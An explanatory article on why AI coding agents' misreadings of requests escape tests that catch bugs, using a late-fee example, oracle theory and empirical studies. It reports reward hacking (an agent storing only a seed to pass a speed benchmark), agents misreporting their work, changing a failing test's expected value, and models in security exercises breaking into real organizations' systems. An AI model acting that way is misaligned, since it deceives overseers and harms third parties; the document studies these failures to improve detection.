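# Specification Errors and Execution Errors in AI Agents: Why a Misread Request Is Harder to Detect Than a Bug

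## The two kinds of error and how to tell them apart

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A coding agent, for example, takes a request in plain language, edits the files of a software project, runs tests and reports that it has finished. The result can be wrong in two ways. In an execution error, the agent tries to do what the user wanted but makes a mistake in the work, which in software is an ordinary bug. In a specification error, the agent does what it set out to do, but that differs from what the user wanted. Engineers worried about this difference decades before agents existed, but it has become more pressing because a single agent now often interprets the request, writes the code and writes the tests that check it.

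### A late fee with two readings

The owner of a small business asks a coding agent to "add a 2% late fee to invoices unpaid after 30 days". The business issued an invoice for $1,000 on 1 March, with payment due on 31 March, and the customer has still not paid on 10 April. If the agent counts the 30 days from the issue date, 40 days have passed and it charges a $20 fee. If it counts from the due date, only 10 days have passed and it charges nothing yet.

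Suppose the owner meant the due date, so that every customer gets 30 days' grace before a fee. That wish, including whatever the owner did not write down, is the intent. The sentence the owner typed is the request. The agent's interpretation of that sentence is its reading, which becomes the target for the code and any tests the agent writes. If the agent counts from the issue date, it has made a misreading, a specification error that arises when the agent interprets the request. Even if the code does exactly what the agent set out to make it do, it bills a customer who owes no fee.

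An agent makes an execution error if it reads the request as the owner meant it but types the rate as 0.2 instead of 0.02. On 10 May, when the invoice is 40 days overdue, the program charges $200 instead of the correct fee of $20.

| Date | Intended fee | Fee if the agent counts from the issue date | Fee if the agent types 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 April | $0 | $20 | $0 |
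| 10 May | $20 | $20 | $200 |

10 April is the only one of these dates that is a discriminating input, meaning one on which the two readings give different results. A test for 10 May exposes the wrong rate but not the wrong start date. The errors also look different to someone who has only the request. A $200 fee on a $1,000 invoice contradicts "2%", but a $20 fee on 10 April is consistent with the request, so recognizing that it is wrong requires knowing what the owner wanted.

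### Verification and validation

The standard names for the two corresponding checks are verification and validation. In 1984 Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American contractor TRW, phrased verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats his wording.

The concern behind the second question is older. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, argued that engineers who turn any given set of specifications into a correct program have not fully met their responsibility, because the software must also be useful to people. He described an order-processing project whose team did excellent structured programming but put too little effort into defining what the whole system should do. The finished system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating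 than the clumsy manual procedure it replaced.

A specification is any explicit statement of required behaviour, from a requirements document down to a single test. *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) defines verification as comparing two descriptions, such as a program and its specification, and validation as comparing a description with people's actual needs. If the specification is precise enough, nobody should be able to dispute the outcome of verification, but validation always involves human judgement, so people can disagree about the result. The program with the 0.2 rate fails verification against any specification that contains the figure 2%. The program that counts from the issue date passes verification against a specification that the agent derived from its own reading of the request, so only validation can reveal the error.

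Recent writing on agents keeps the distinction but doesn't always use the same terms for it. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) follows the older usage, in which a proof verifies that a program has the stated property, and validation assesses whether that property captures what somebody requested. In *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), the "validate" phase checks whether the code meets the specification, which Boehm called verification. So when an agent or a vendor reports that it has validated some work, it is worth asking what it compared the work with.

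### Intent, requirements and three gaps

A more detailed vocabulary comes from Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. It uses six letters, to which the invoice example adds some content:

- *I* is the intent, what the responsible people want the software to do once it is in use. It has no authoritative written form, because any written statement of it belongs to *R*.
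- *R* is the requirements, the recorded constraints on acceptable behaviour. In the example, *R* is one sentence long.
- *M* is the environment model, the conditions that the evaluation assumes (the word has nothing to do with language models). The agent might assume that the accounts show each payment on the day the customer makes it.
- *W* is the real world, where a bank transfer may take three days to appear.
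- *P* is the implementation: the fee code and its configuration.
- *E* is the evaluator, whatever accepts or rejects *P*. It may be a test suite, a code review or a formal proof.

The agent revises *P* until *E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass, while *R*, *M* and *E* stay fixed throughout the run. A false acceptance occurs when *E* passes a *P* that would violate *I* under some relevant condition in *W*. A false acceptance may cause no harm, because that condition may never arise.

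Three gaps can lead to a false acceptance. The requirement gap is the difference between *R* and *I*. The owner's sentence has one because it does not specify the start date. The model gap is the difference between *M* and *W*. If a customer pays on 29 April and the transfer appears on 2 May, a program that counts correctly from the due date still finds an unpaid invoice on 1 May and charges $20. The evaluation gap is between *E* and the requirements it enforces. *E* accepts *P* although *P* violates *R* in a situation that *M* includes, usually because the tests do not cover that situation. For example, a program with the 0.2 rate passes if every test uses a date on which no fee is due.

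Krentsel and colleagues place the evaluation gap inside the loop. For a fixed *R* and *M*, more thorough checking can in principle close it, and a sound formal proof does close it. The requirement gap and the model gap lie outside the loop, so checking *P* against *R* under *M* cannot narrow them. The researchers argue that, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap has closed.

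The phrase "evaluation gap" has a second meaning in the literature. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, define it as the probability that a program passes the tests its builder can see, minus the probability that it passes hidden tests from the same specification. They call the distance between specification and program the conformance gap.

According to the Berkeley paper, a requirement gap can have four sources. The first is omission. "Put and get values" leaves out that a database should keep the values through a crash, and the late-fee request leaves out what happens to a partly paid invoice. The second is ambiguity, as when "prioritize VIP traffic" means different things to a networking team and a billing team. The third is conflict between requirements. A strict limit on response time may be incompatible with encrypting every request, and the owner's new fee may be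 incompatible with a contract that promises one customer no fees. The fourth is a change in intent. If the owner moves to a 60-day grace period in June, a fee rule that was right in May becomes wrong even though the rule hasn't changed.

Experience on large projects at TRW suggests that ambiguity deserves the most suspicion. *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) reported that omissions and plain errors were common in requirements, but that ambiguities which looked definitive were more common, and that people discovered the conflicting interpretations only much later. Boehm's remedy was to ask whether each requirement was testable. For example, "real-time response to status queries" can't be tested, but a limit of 2 seconds for one type of query and 10 seconds for another can. This check can miss the ambiguity in the late-fee request, which looks testable because it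 already contains two numbers. The missing start date becomes apparent only when someone writes a test with actual dates, and an agent writing that test can choose a start date without saying so.

### The agent's reading

None of the six letters stands for the agent's reading of *R*. The agent in the loop works from that reading, which can differ from *R* even when *R* is clear. Suppose the owner had written "30 days after the due date" and the agent counted from the issue date anyway. *R* matches *I*, so there is no requirement gap.

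Krentsel and colleagues come close to accounting for misreadings when they describe hallucination, in which an agent acts on a fabricated version of *R* or *M*. In their example, an agent silently drops duplicate refund requests because it has invented a rule requiring it to. A late-fee agent that added a minimum charge of $5 would likewise be acting on an invented rule. But they apply the idea to inventions, not to misreadings of words that are really there. If an agent misreads a clear *R* and *P* violates it as a result, they diagnose an implementation defect, as they would for a mistyped rate.

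Sion and April write *S* for the specification and *Ŝ* for the agent's interpretation of it. The agent derives both the program and its own tests from *Ŝ*, so if *Ŝ* differs from *S*, the program can pass the tests even though both are inconsistent with *S*. This is a good reason not to classify a misreading as a bug. A rate mistyped in one place will fail a test that expects $20, but a misread start date is likely to be wrong in the tests too.

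The owner turns an intent into a request, the agent forms a reading of the request, and then it writes code from that reading. An execution error occurs in the last step. A specification error occurs in either of the first two, so it does not always involve a misreading. If the owner absent-mindedly types "30 days after the issue date" and the agent does exactly that, the agent has read the request correctly, but the customer still gets a bill the owner never wanted.

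### Three questions for a wrong result

To classify a failure, one can walk back along that path from the code.

1. Does the work do what the agent says it does? If not, there is an execution error.
2. Does what the agent says match the request? If not, the agent has misread a clear request or invented a requirement.
3. Does the request match the intent? If not, there is a requirement gap, and the next thing to find out is whether it came from omission, ambiguity, conflict or change.

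The mistyped rate fails the first question, because the agent reports a 2% fee but the program charges 20%. The agent that counts from the issue date passes the first question if it reports that start date. It also passes the second, because the owner's sentence can be read that way. It fails the third, because the sentence doesn't settle what the owner wanted. This is still a misreading, because the agent's target differs from the owner's intent, even though the request left the choice open. If the owner had used the clearer wording, "30 days after the due date", the same code would fail the second question.

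Answering the first question requires a usable statement of how the agent interpreted the request, and agents do not always give one. The summary "Added a 2% late fee for invoices unpaid after 30 days" only repeats the request and describes both programs equally well. It is better to ask the agent which date it counts the 30 days from, or what the customer owes on 10 April.

All three questions are still worth asking after one has revealed a fault. An agent could both count from the issue date and type 0.2 as the rate. The customer would then get a $200 fee on 10 April, somebody would notice, and correcting the rate would reduce the fee to $20. The repair would look complete, but the correct fee on that date is zero.

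If all three answers are yes and the result is still wrong, the environment is probably the cause, as with the slow bank transfer. The repair depends on the kind of error. For an implementation defect, Krentsel and colleagues recommend revising *P* and adding a check to *E* so that the defect cannot return unnoticed. For a requirement gap, somebody with authority over the intent has to revise *R*, often after evidence from live use exposes the problem, and then extend *E* to match. For a model gap, the repair starts with *M*, *E*, or the monitors and controls around the running system. When a defect comes from misreading a clear request, a person should also check the agent's tests for the same mistake.

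### Misreading the request and gaming the tests

Work can also pass every check without doing what was intended, because the checks rewarded the wrong behaviour. The Berkeley paper's main example is an agent told to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on demand. The new version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only a seed, a starting number from which it could calculate each value on request. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells the case from a talk by Ion Stoica, one of the paper's authors, and judges the result a failure by any reasonable standard for a database.

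Both outer gaps were present. The requirements *R* never stated that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, and the benchmark used values that a program could reconstruct, although real clients' data generally can't be reconstructed. Fixing either the requirements or the test data would have left the other problem in place.

Krentsel and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, which they define as a false acceptance in which the loop selects an implementation because behaviour that violates the intent improves the score through a requirement gap or a model gap. It doesn't require deception or a wish to evade the test. A cleaning robot rewarded for the dust it collects may tip dirt onto the floor and sweep it up again simply because that scores well.

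Reward hacking differs from an honest misreading because the agent has a score to gain. Skipping storage made the database faster, and speed was the objective. The late-fee agent gained nothing by counting from the issue date, since it could have passed its own tests just as easily with the due date. The Berkeley paper also separates reward hacking from an ordinary bug that slips past the tests. Programs that do several things at once use locks to stop one operation from interfering with another. A locking mistake that escapes the tests is only a false acceptance. It is reward hacking if the agent removes the locks to gain speed and the evaluator accepts the result because no test workload is heavy enough to expose the interference.

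Sion and April make the same distinction by looking at the tests. When the loop ends once the visible tests pass, those tests act as a reward, and far more programs pass them than satisfy the specification. Code and tests can share a misinterpretation even without pressure to pass the tests. The distinction can be hard to apply in practice because it depends on why the loop ended with a particular program. A record of the attempts and their scores may show this when the finished code does not.

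### Where the classification is open to dispute

The key-value store can be classified in more than one way. Its makers count the missing storage rule as a requirement gap, because *R* contains only what somebody recorded, and they admit that they had not thought to record this. Yet they also call it basic common sense that a store preserves its clients' values, and expect that a human expert would have rejected the fast version. On that view, the word "store" already included the requirement, so the program violated *R* and the tests that passed it had an evaluation gap. Which label fits depends on how much shared background knowledge counts as part of a request. Either label leads to much the same repairs, which are to write the rule down and change the benchmark.

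The answers to the second and third questions are also doubtful, since an agent's owner will tend to think that the request was clear. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests giving the same specification to two engineers, or to two independent language models, and comparing what the resulting programs visibly do. If they differ, the specification is ambiguous. For the late fee, the owner's sentence would be shown to be ambiguous if one program billed on 10 April and another did not. Agreement is weaker evidence that a specification is clear. Sion and April point out that two agents running on the same model share training data and tendencies, so they may well agree on a reading that the owner never had in mind.

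Sometimes the person had not yet formed an intent for the agent to match. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) observes that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes what they left out. An owner may not have thought about start dates until a customer complained. The Berkeley paper gives the example of a manager who realises that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure one. The agent's work may have been wrong all along, or the manager's wishes may have changed. In the paper's terms, a program that satisfied the intent when it was accepted and became unacceptable later is not a false acceptance. Telling the two cases apart requires guessing what the person would have said if asked beforehand, and people cannot reliably report that afterwards.

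Definitions that rest on specifications are also hard to apply when there is hardly any specification. In *the difference between verification and validation* (2010), Easterbrook, who had drafted guidance on the two terms for a NASA facility in the 1990s, notes that climate models do not and cannot have detailed specifications, because scientists build them by repeated refinement. He advised practitioners to forget the distinction once they had understood it, and to choose techniques by the question each one can help them answer. A one-sentence request to an agent is similar in that it specifies very little.

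Finally, the label depends on what the work is checked against. Pezzè and Young stress that "specification" and "implementation" are roles, and that one document can play both. Suppose one agent turns the owner's request into a plan that counts from the issue date, and another writes code that follows the plan exactly. The code is correct relative to the plan but contains a specification error relative to the owner's intent. Long tasks produce many such cases. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on data analyses that ran over dozens of requests, and it uses a separate label, "cascade error", for a step that was correct in itself but built on a wrong earlier result. An AI coding agent assigned the labels and human auditors checked them. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so they classified some failures differently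 even with written definitions.

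## Why a misreading passes the checks that a bug fails

What the work is checked against determines both how an error is labelled and how likely anyone is to notice it. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, a thesis on pilots' errors, describes three parts to detecting an error after an action: feedback about the result, an expected result, and a process that compares the two. A software test has the same parts. The program's output is the feedback, the value written into the test is the expected result, and the test compares them. An error is detected only if it makes the feedback differ from the expected result.

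An ordinary bug does this because it changes the output and leaves the expected result alone. A misreading changes both, so they still match.

### Testing the late fee

In the late-fee example, the agent decides that "after 30 days" means 30 days from the issue date and writes code that charges the fee from 1 April onwards. It then writes tests, using the same decision to work out the correct results. If a test fails, the agent changes the code until the test passes, then reports that the fee works and that all tests pass. After reading the owner's one-sentence request, the agent never checks its work against what the owner wanted.

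Suppose the agent tests 20 March and 15 May. Under both readings, the fee is $0 on 20 March and $20 on 15 May, which is 75 days after the issue date and 45 days after the due date. The readings give different fees only from 1 to 30 April. Both programs are therefore certain to pass both tests, so the passes are no evidence about which reading the owner meant. More tests in early March or late May would not add any.

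More careful testing by the same agent doesn't help either. Programmers often test the edges of a rule, so a careful agent would add tests for 31 March and 1 April. The second date is a discriminating input, but the agent has calculated the expected fee from its own reading. The test passes because that fee is $20, the same amount the program charges.

The table compares the program that has only the mistyped rate with the program that has only the wrong start date.

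| Check | What it compares the program with | Exposes the 0.2 rate? | Exposes the wrong start date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The rules of the programming language | No | No |
| Agent's test for 20 March | The agent's reading | No | No |
| Agent's test for 10 April | The agent's reading | No | No |
| Agent's test for 15 May | The agent's reading | Yes | No |
| Owner's test for 10 April | The owner's intent | No | Yes |

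Compilers and crashes expose cruder bugs, such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero. The wrong rate compiles because 0.2 is a valid number, but it fails the test for 15 May. The wrong start date passes every check the agent can run alone. The owner's test for 10 April would miss the wrong rate, because no fee is due that day whatever the rate.

The agent's tests can even lead it to undo a correct result. Suppose the agent means to count from the issue date but uses the due-date field by mistake, so the program does what the owner wanted. The test for 1 April expects $20, gets $0 and fails. The agent then changes the code to count from the issue date, and customers are charged fees a month early.

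The software company madewithlove describes a similar case on its blog. An agent makes a late fee start after 30 days, although the business rule is 14, and writes a test that expects the wrong fee on day 31. The company advises reviewers to read the tests before the code, because someone who knows the business can judge whether each expected value is right. An owner who reads "1 April: $20" in a test at the edge of the rule may spot the misreading at a glance, but the advice works badly for 20 March and 15 May, because those expected fees are correct. Krentsel and colleagues note that agents routinely call software packages that do not exist, so the post goes too far when it says that AI no longer makes structural coding mistakes.

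### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed output is right. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research that followed and found that researchers had made great progress on generating test inputs automatically, but that none of those advances supplied the right answer for each input. A computer can produce a thousand invoice dates in a moment, but somebody or something still has to decide what the customer owes on each one.

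The survey defines an oracle *D* as a function that takes what a tester did to a program and what the tester observed, and returns true or false. The function is partial, so it may give no answer for some cases. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Two properties relate them:

- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), so that everything it accepts is right.
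- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), so that it accepts everything that is right.

The agent's test for 10 April has neither property. It accepts a program that wrongly charges $20 and rejects one that correctly charges $0. A suite that tests only 20 March and 15 May has a milder fault, because it doesn't check any date in April. Testing more dates can fix that gap, but correcting a wrong expected value requires somebody to know *G*. Barr and colleagues point out that nobody can know *G* except in the most trivial cases.

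In practice, testers use substitutes. The survey sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of substitute they studied. Of these, 317 studied oracles that come from a formal specification, and 245 studied oracles that testers derive from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation. Another 76 studied implicit oracles, which look for behavior that would be wrong in almost any program. The remaining 56 studied how to test without an automatic oracle.

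Checks catch bugs more easily largely because of implicit oracles. A crash is almost always a fault, whatever the program's purpose, so a tool can detect one without knowing what anyone intended. It can also search for faults by fuzzing, which means feeding the program random inputs until something breaks. Charging $20 on 10 April breaks no such general rule, since many businesses do charge from the issue date.

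Derived oracles can catch more errors, but testers have to choose them with care. One method, metamorphic testing, checks a known relationship between outputs instead of a single correct value. For instance, doubling the amount of an invoice should double the late fee. A program passes this test whether it counts from the issue date or the due date, and it also passes with the 0.2 rate. A better test checks that moving the due date back by ten days, with the issue date unchanged, moves the start of the fee back by ten days. The program that counts from the issue date fails this test, but only someone who already believed that the fee depends on the due date would think to write it.

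When no automatic oracle is adequate, a person who knows what the program is for has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pastore's research team paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to do this. The approach was feasible, but the workers needed enough documentation to tell correct results from incorrect ones. A stranger who has only the late-fee request knows no more about what was intended than the agent that wrote the test.

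### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists have studied a similar asymmetry in how people notice their own errors. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, James Reason classifies errors by intention. A person makes a slip, or a lapse if memory fails, when their actions do not go as planned. They make a mistake when their actions go as planned but do not achieve what they wanted, probably because the plan was inadequate. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, like the mistyped late-fee rate, while one who uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake.

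Reason predicted that people would quickly detect their own slips but would often need someone else to point out their mistakes. The clearest supporting figures come from a 1984 experiment by Allwood, which Alexander summarizes. Sixteen people solved two statistical problems while thinking aloud. They noticed 87% of their execution errors, which correspond to slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method, which correspond to mistakes. In 64% of execution errors, the person suddenly suspected a particular error, compared with only 23% of method errors. A slightly larger share of method errors, 26%, came to light because a result looked odd.

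A later experiment, by Rizzo and colleagues in 1987, gave mixed results. Sixteen people searched a database under two conditions and noticed 1,097 of the 1,277 errors recorded. The researchers separated mistakes in applying a familiar rule from mistakes in working out something new.

| Share of errors that people failed to notice | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses | 16% | 5% |
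| Mistakes in applying a familiar rule | 14% | 6% |
| Mistakes in working out something new | 18% | 32% |

The only large difference is for the new problems in the second condition. A likely reason is that someone doing a familiar task has a definite idea of what the result should look like, even if the method is wrong, while someone solving a new problem may not. That fits the idea that people detect errors by comparison better than it fits a simple rule that mistakes are always harder to see.

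Alexander's data come from 245 incident reports in an American aviation safety database. Where the reports showed who had noticed the error, air traffic controllers had detected 60% of the slips and 56% of the mistakes. The person who made the error had detected 14% of the slips and 19% of the mistakes. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results seem to contradict Reason, but Alexander suspects that pilots correct most slips before there is anything to report, which would explain why slips made up only 20% of the errors. Incident reports can't settle the question because they leave out the errors that people catch early.

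Many of the mistakes arose because a pilot and a controller misunderstood each other about a clearance, the instruction that tells a pilot where to fly. A pilot who has misunderstood a clearance can check the instruments repeatedly and find that the aircraft is doing just what the pilot thinks it should. The controller knows what the clearance was meant to be and sees on a screen that the aircraft is not following it.

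*Behind Human Error* (Woods and colleagues, 1994) reports a similar finding from nuclear control rooms, based on a 1987 synthesis by David Woods and others of several studies of simulated and real emergencies. When operators misjudged the state of the plant, the correction came mainly from other crew members who brought a fresh point of view. Operators who had settled on an explanation tended to miss contrary evidence or explain it away. They misjudged the plant, not anyone's instructions, so their error is closer to a wrong environment model than to a misread request. The mechanism is similar, though, because they judged each new reading by the belief that needed correcting.

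A 1962 study by Barker, included in Alexander's review, shows how errors can go unnoticed when people work from a copy and don't check it against the original. An observer watched nine nurses give medication in a hospital and recorded 93 errors, none of which the nurses noticed. The nurses worked from medication cards, which nobody rechecked against the doctors' original orders. Barker estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 medication errors a year, compared with 36 reports. Many of these errors were omissions or late doses, so the cards don't explain them all. But if a card listed the wrong dose, a nurse could follow it exactly and have no reason to suspect an error.

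All this research is about people, and language models may not notice errors in the same proportions. Misreadings may also be harder to detect than the mistakes in Reason's classification. The doctor with the wrong formula still wants the patient to recover, and may notice that the patient is getting worse. An agent that has misread a request is working towards something the owner didn't want, so even complete success by its own standard gives it no sign that anything is wrong.

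### What remains after the tests pass

Some assumed figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent's work has a 20% chance of containing a bug and, independently, a 10% chance of containing a misreading. The same agent writes the tests, which catch 90% of bugs and 5% of misreadings. They catch a few misreadings because the agent may take an ambiguous sentence one way while writing the code and another way while writing the tests. In 1,000 such tasks, the expected numbers are these:

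| Errors in the work | Tasks | Tasks that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 720 |
| Bug only | 180 | 18 |
| Misreading only | 80 | 76 |
| Both | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 816 |

About 20 of the 816 passing tasks contain a bug, which is 2.4%. About 78 contain a misreading, which is 9.5%. In general, if an error has probability *p* and the tests catch a share *d* of such errors, the probability that remains after a pass is

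*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Passing the tests multiplies the odds of each kind of error by the share of those errors that the tests miss. The odds of a bug fall from 1:4 to 1:40, while the odds of a misreading fall only from 1:9 to about 1:9.5.

Passing the tests raises the chance that the work has neither error from 72% to 88%. It also changes which error is more likely in work that is still faulty. Before testing, 36% of faulty tasks contain a misreading, and afterwards 81% do. An owner with a little time to review work that has passed its tests should therefore spend it checking whether the agent understood the request.

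Better tests of the same kind do little to reduce the risk of a misreading. If they caught 99% of bugs instead of 90%, the risk of a bug would fall to 0.2%, but the risk of a misreading would stay at 9.5%. To bring the misreading risk down to 2.4% as well, the tests would have to catch more than three quarters of misreadings. Agents usually repair failed work instead of discarding it, but this hardly changes the result. If every repair succeeds, 2% of the finished tasks contain a bug and 9.5% contain a misreading.

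The result depends heavily on the starting figures. With a 2% chance of a misreading instead of 10%, the risk left after the tests pass would be 1.9%, below the risk of a bug. How often agents misread real requests therefore matters as much as how well the tests work. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, which may be wrong. If difficult tasks produce both, passing the tests is a sign that the task was easy, and the risk of a misreading falls somewhat further than calculated.

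### Silent bugs

Some bugs are as hard to detect as any misreading. For example, two copies of the billing program may run at the same time. Each checks the same invoice, finds no late fee and adds one, so the customer owes $40 instead of $20. This is a race condition, a fault whose result depends on the timing of operations that run together. The agent meant to add only one fee, but a test that runs one copy at a time will pass every time.

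The expected result is right in this case, however, and the tests pass because they have never created the timing that produces the wrong output. Heavier testing against the same expected result can expose the bug. Race detectors can also help, and the survey by Barr and colleagues lists race detection among the earliest work on implicit oracles. A race detector looks for operations that can interfere with each other, so it needs no definition of a late fee. If the agent has misread the request, it can add tests and computing time indefinitely without getting any closer to finding the error.

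A bug can also get into the expected result. Suppose the agent's test calculates the expected fee from the same stored rate that the program uses. If that rate is mistyped as 0.2, the expected fee on 15 May is $200 and the program charges $200, so the test passes. The same thing happens if the agent runs the program and saves the amount it charged as the correct answer for future tests. Past output is a common source for derived oracles and is useful for detecting later changes, but it preserves any errors the program had when the output was recorded. In both cases the mistyped rate is still an execution error, but the check misses it, as it would miss a misreading, because the expected result contains the same error.

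### Misreadings that fail at once

Conversely, a wrong idea in the agent's reading can fail as soon as it is tested against something the agent did not make. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent compression service. An evaluator that runs the code catches this immediately because the call fails. Strictly, this agent is wrong about its environment rather than the request, but a misread request can fail in the same way.

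Suppose the owner's software already has a test for reminder letters, written without late fees in mind, which checks that a customer who is ten days late gets a letter with a balance of $1,000. The issue-date program produces a letter for $1,020, so the test fails. The test catches the misreading because its expected balance came from somebody who knew how the business treats its customers. But the new fee was supposed to change some balances, so the agent may conclude that the test is out of date and change the expected balance to $1,020.

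Acting in the outside world exposes a misreading only if something there blocks the action or the agent gives enough weight to evidence against its assumption. Krentsel and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which Claude models took part in security exercises, where the task is to break into a practice system. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access. In three of the 141,006 runs that reviewers examined, a misconfigured partner environment let the models reach the internet, and they got into the live systems of three organizations. Nothing blocked them, and they kept treating the systems as part of the exercise despite evidence that they were real.

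### Would a complete specification remove the difference?

An advocate of thorough specifications may object that misreadings are hard to detect only because requests are sloppy. If the owner had specified everything, a fee on 10 April would contradict the specification, and the misreading would fail a test like any bug.

For small, closed problems this is true. Krentsel and colleagues use the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255. Its required output is (*x* + *y*) mod 256. If that sum is all anyone wants from the circuit, the specification captures the intent exactly, and a checker can try all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and catch any misreading that affects the output. Even then, the guarantee covers only the sum, and speed, power consumption and behaviour in the heat would each need a further specification.

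Most requests are not like this, and the Berkeley researchers explain why more effort at the start won't change that. People can often judge a case when they see it but can't state the general rule behind their judgement. A specification that covered every relevant situation would also need a list of those situations, which nobody has for a changing world. An AI system that learned to predict the owner's judgements wouldn't solve the problem, because it could match every past judgement and still get a new case wrong.

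The objection also does not account for an agent misreading even a clear specification. Tests can reliably catch such a misreading only if they are written from the specification without relying on that agent's interpretation. A complete specification makes such tests possible, but does not ensure that anyone writes them.

The objection is right that each detail can help without the rest. The owner can expose this misreading without specifying the whole billing system. One line, "an invoice due on 31 March has no late fee on 10 April", is enough if it becomes a test that the agent may not alter. The owner also only has to judge a concrete case, which people tend to find easier than stating a rule.

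### What the asymmetry depends on

A misreading is harder to detect than a bug to the extent that the checks take their expected results from the same reading as the code. The old reminder test caught the wrong start date because its expected result came from a different source. The test that used the program's own rate lacked that independence, so it missed a plain bug. A test from a separate source must also use a case where the readings give different results. A test that the owner wrote for 15 May would pass under both readings.

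In the calculation above, more testing by the same agent mainly raises the 90%, the share of bugs that the tests catch. Raising the 5%, the share of misreadings they catch, takes information about the intent that the agent didn't use when writing the code. When an agent reports that all tests pass, it therefore helps to know who decided the expected results and what information they used.

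## How often agents misread requests, and how often they write bugs

The calculation in the previous section assumed that 10% of an agent's tasks contain a misreading and 20% contain a bug. The real rates are difficult to measure because counting misreadings requires some record of what the person wanted. Researchers have used substitutes for that record, such as developers' complaints, the code a project eventually accepted, and a working program the agent had to copy. Misreadings tend to outnumber bugs when the request leaves a lot unsaid, while bugs tend to be more common when the agent has a detailed specification or a working program to consult.

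### Complaints from developers

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026, so newer models have replaced most of the models used. The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. In one, a developer asked whether a list could have pages, and the agent made the list load more items as the user scrolled. The developer then had to ask how to reach the next page.

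GPT-5.4 read the sessions and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, it discarded those that the quoted evidence did not support, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. GPT-5.4 also labelled what had gone wrong in each episode. About 30% received more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | In code editors | On the command line |
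|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

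Overall, episodes of misread intent were about 1.5 times as common as episodes of faulty code. The ratio was 1.2 in code editors and 2.9 on the command line, where developers tend to hand over broader tasks. The two settings also differ in the agents used and the kinds of work done, so the broader tasks may not explain the gap.

The labels for misread intent and faulty code correspond fairly well to misreadings and execution errors. GPT-5.4 applied the misread-intent label when the request was ambiguous and the agent misinterpreted it, and the faulty-code label when the agent had the right task but implemented it incorrectly. The largest category, violated constraints, is harder to classify. For example, one developer asked for a minimal database change and the agent turned it into a full migration. The agent may have misunderstood the limit, forgotten it or disregarded it, and it is rarely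 possible to tell which from a chat log. For 73.68% of violated constraints, the assigned cause was "instruction-following failure", a label for cases where the log contains no evidence of a more specific cause. Some of these are probably misreadings of clear requests, so the total share of misreadings may be higher than 26.95%.

The data include only errors that a developer noticed and mentioned, which could distort the comparison in either direction. Developers often fix a small bug themselves without telling the agent, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore undercount faulty code. But misreadings also go uncounted when developers don't notice them, and they are probably harder to notice than bugs. If developers mention half of all misreadings but only a quarter of bugs, the true ratio would be 0.75 misreadings per bug instead of the observed 1.5. If they mention a quarter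 of misreadings and half of bugs, it would be 3. We can't tell from the logs which is closer to the truth.

Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) had a resolution visible in the log. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The self-correction figure is low largely because of how the researchers defined an episode. An agent that repairs a mistake before the developer says anything produces no episode, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents catch their own errors. The differences between kinds of error are more informative. Among resolved episodes with a malformed command, agents corrected themselves 20.21% of the time, because the system usually reports such an error at once.

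Episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code made up a shrinking share of these episodes, while violated constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share. The share involving misread intent showed no significant trend in either setting. These trends fit the idea that training has improved agents' code faster than their understanding of what developers want, although the mix of users and tasks also changed over the period.

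### Where failed attempts first went wrong

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' work with changes that real projects had already accepted. The tasks were 163 bug reports and feature requests from 31 Python or Java projects. Three coding agents, each paired with six models, attempted every task twice, for a total of 5,868 runs. Of these, 31.5% succeeded, meaning that the agent's code passed the project's tests.

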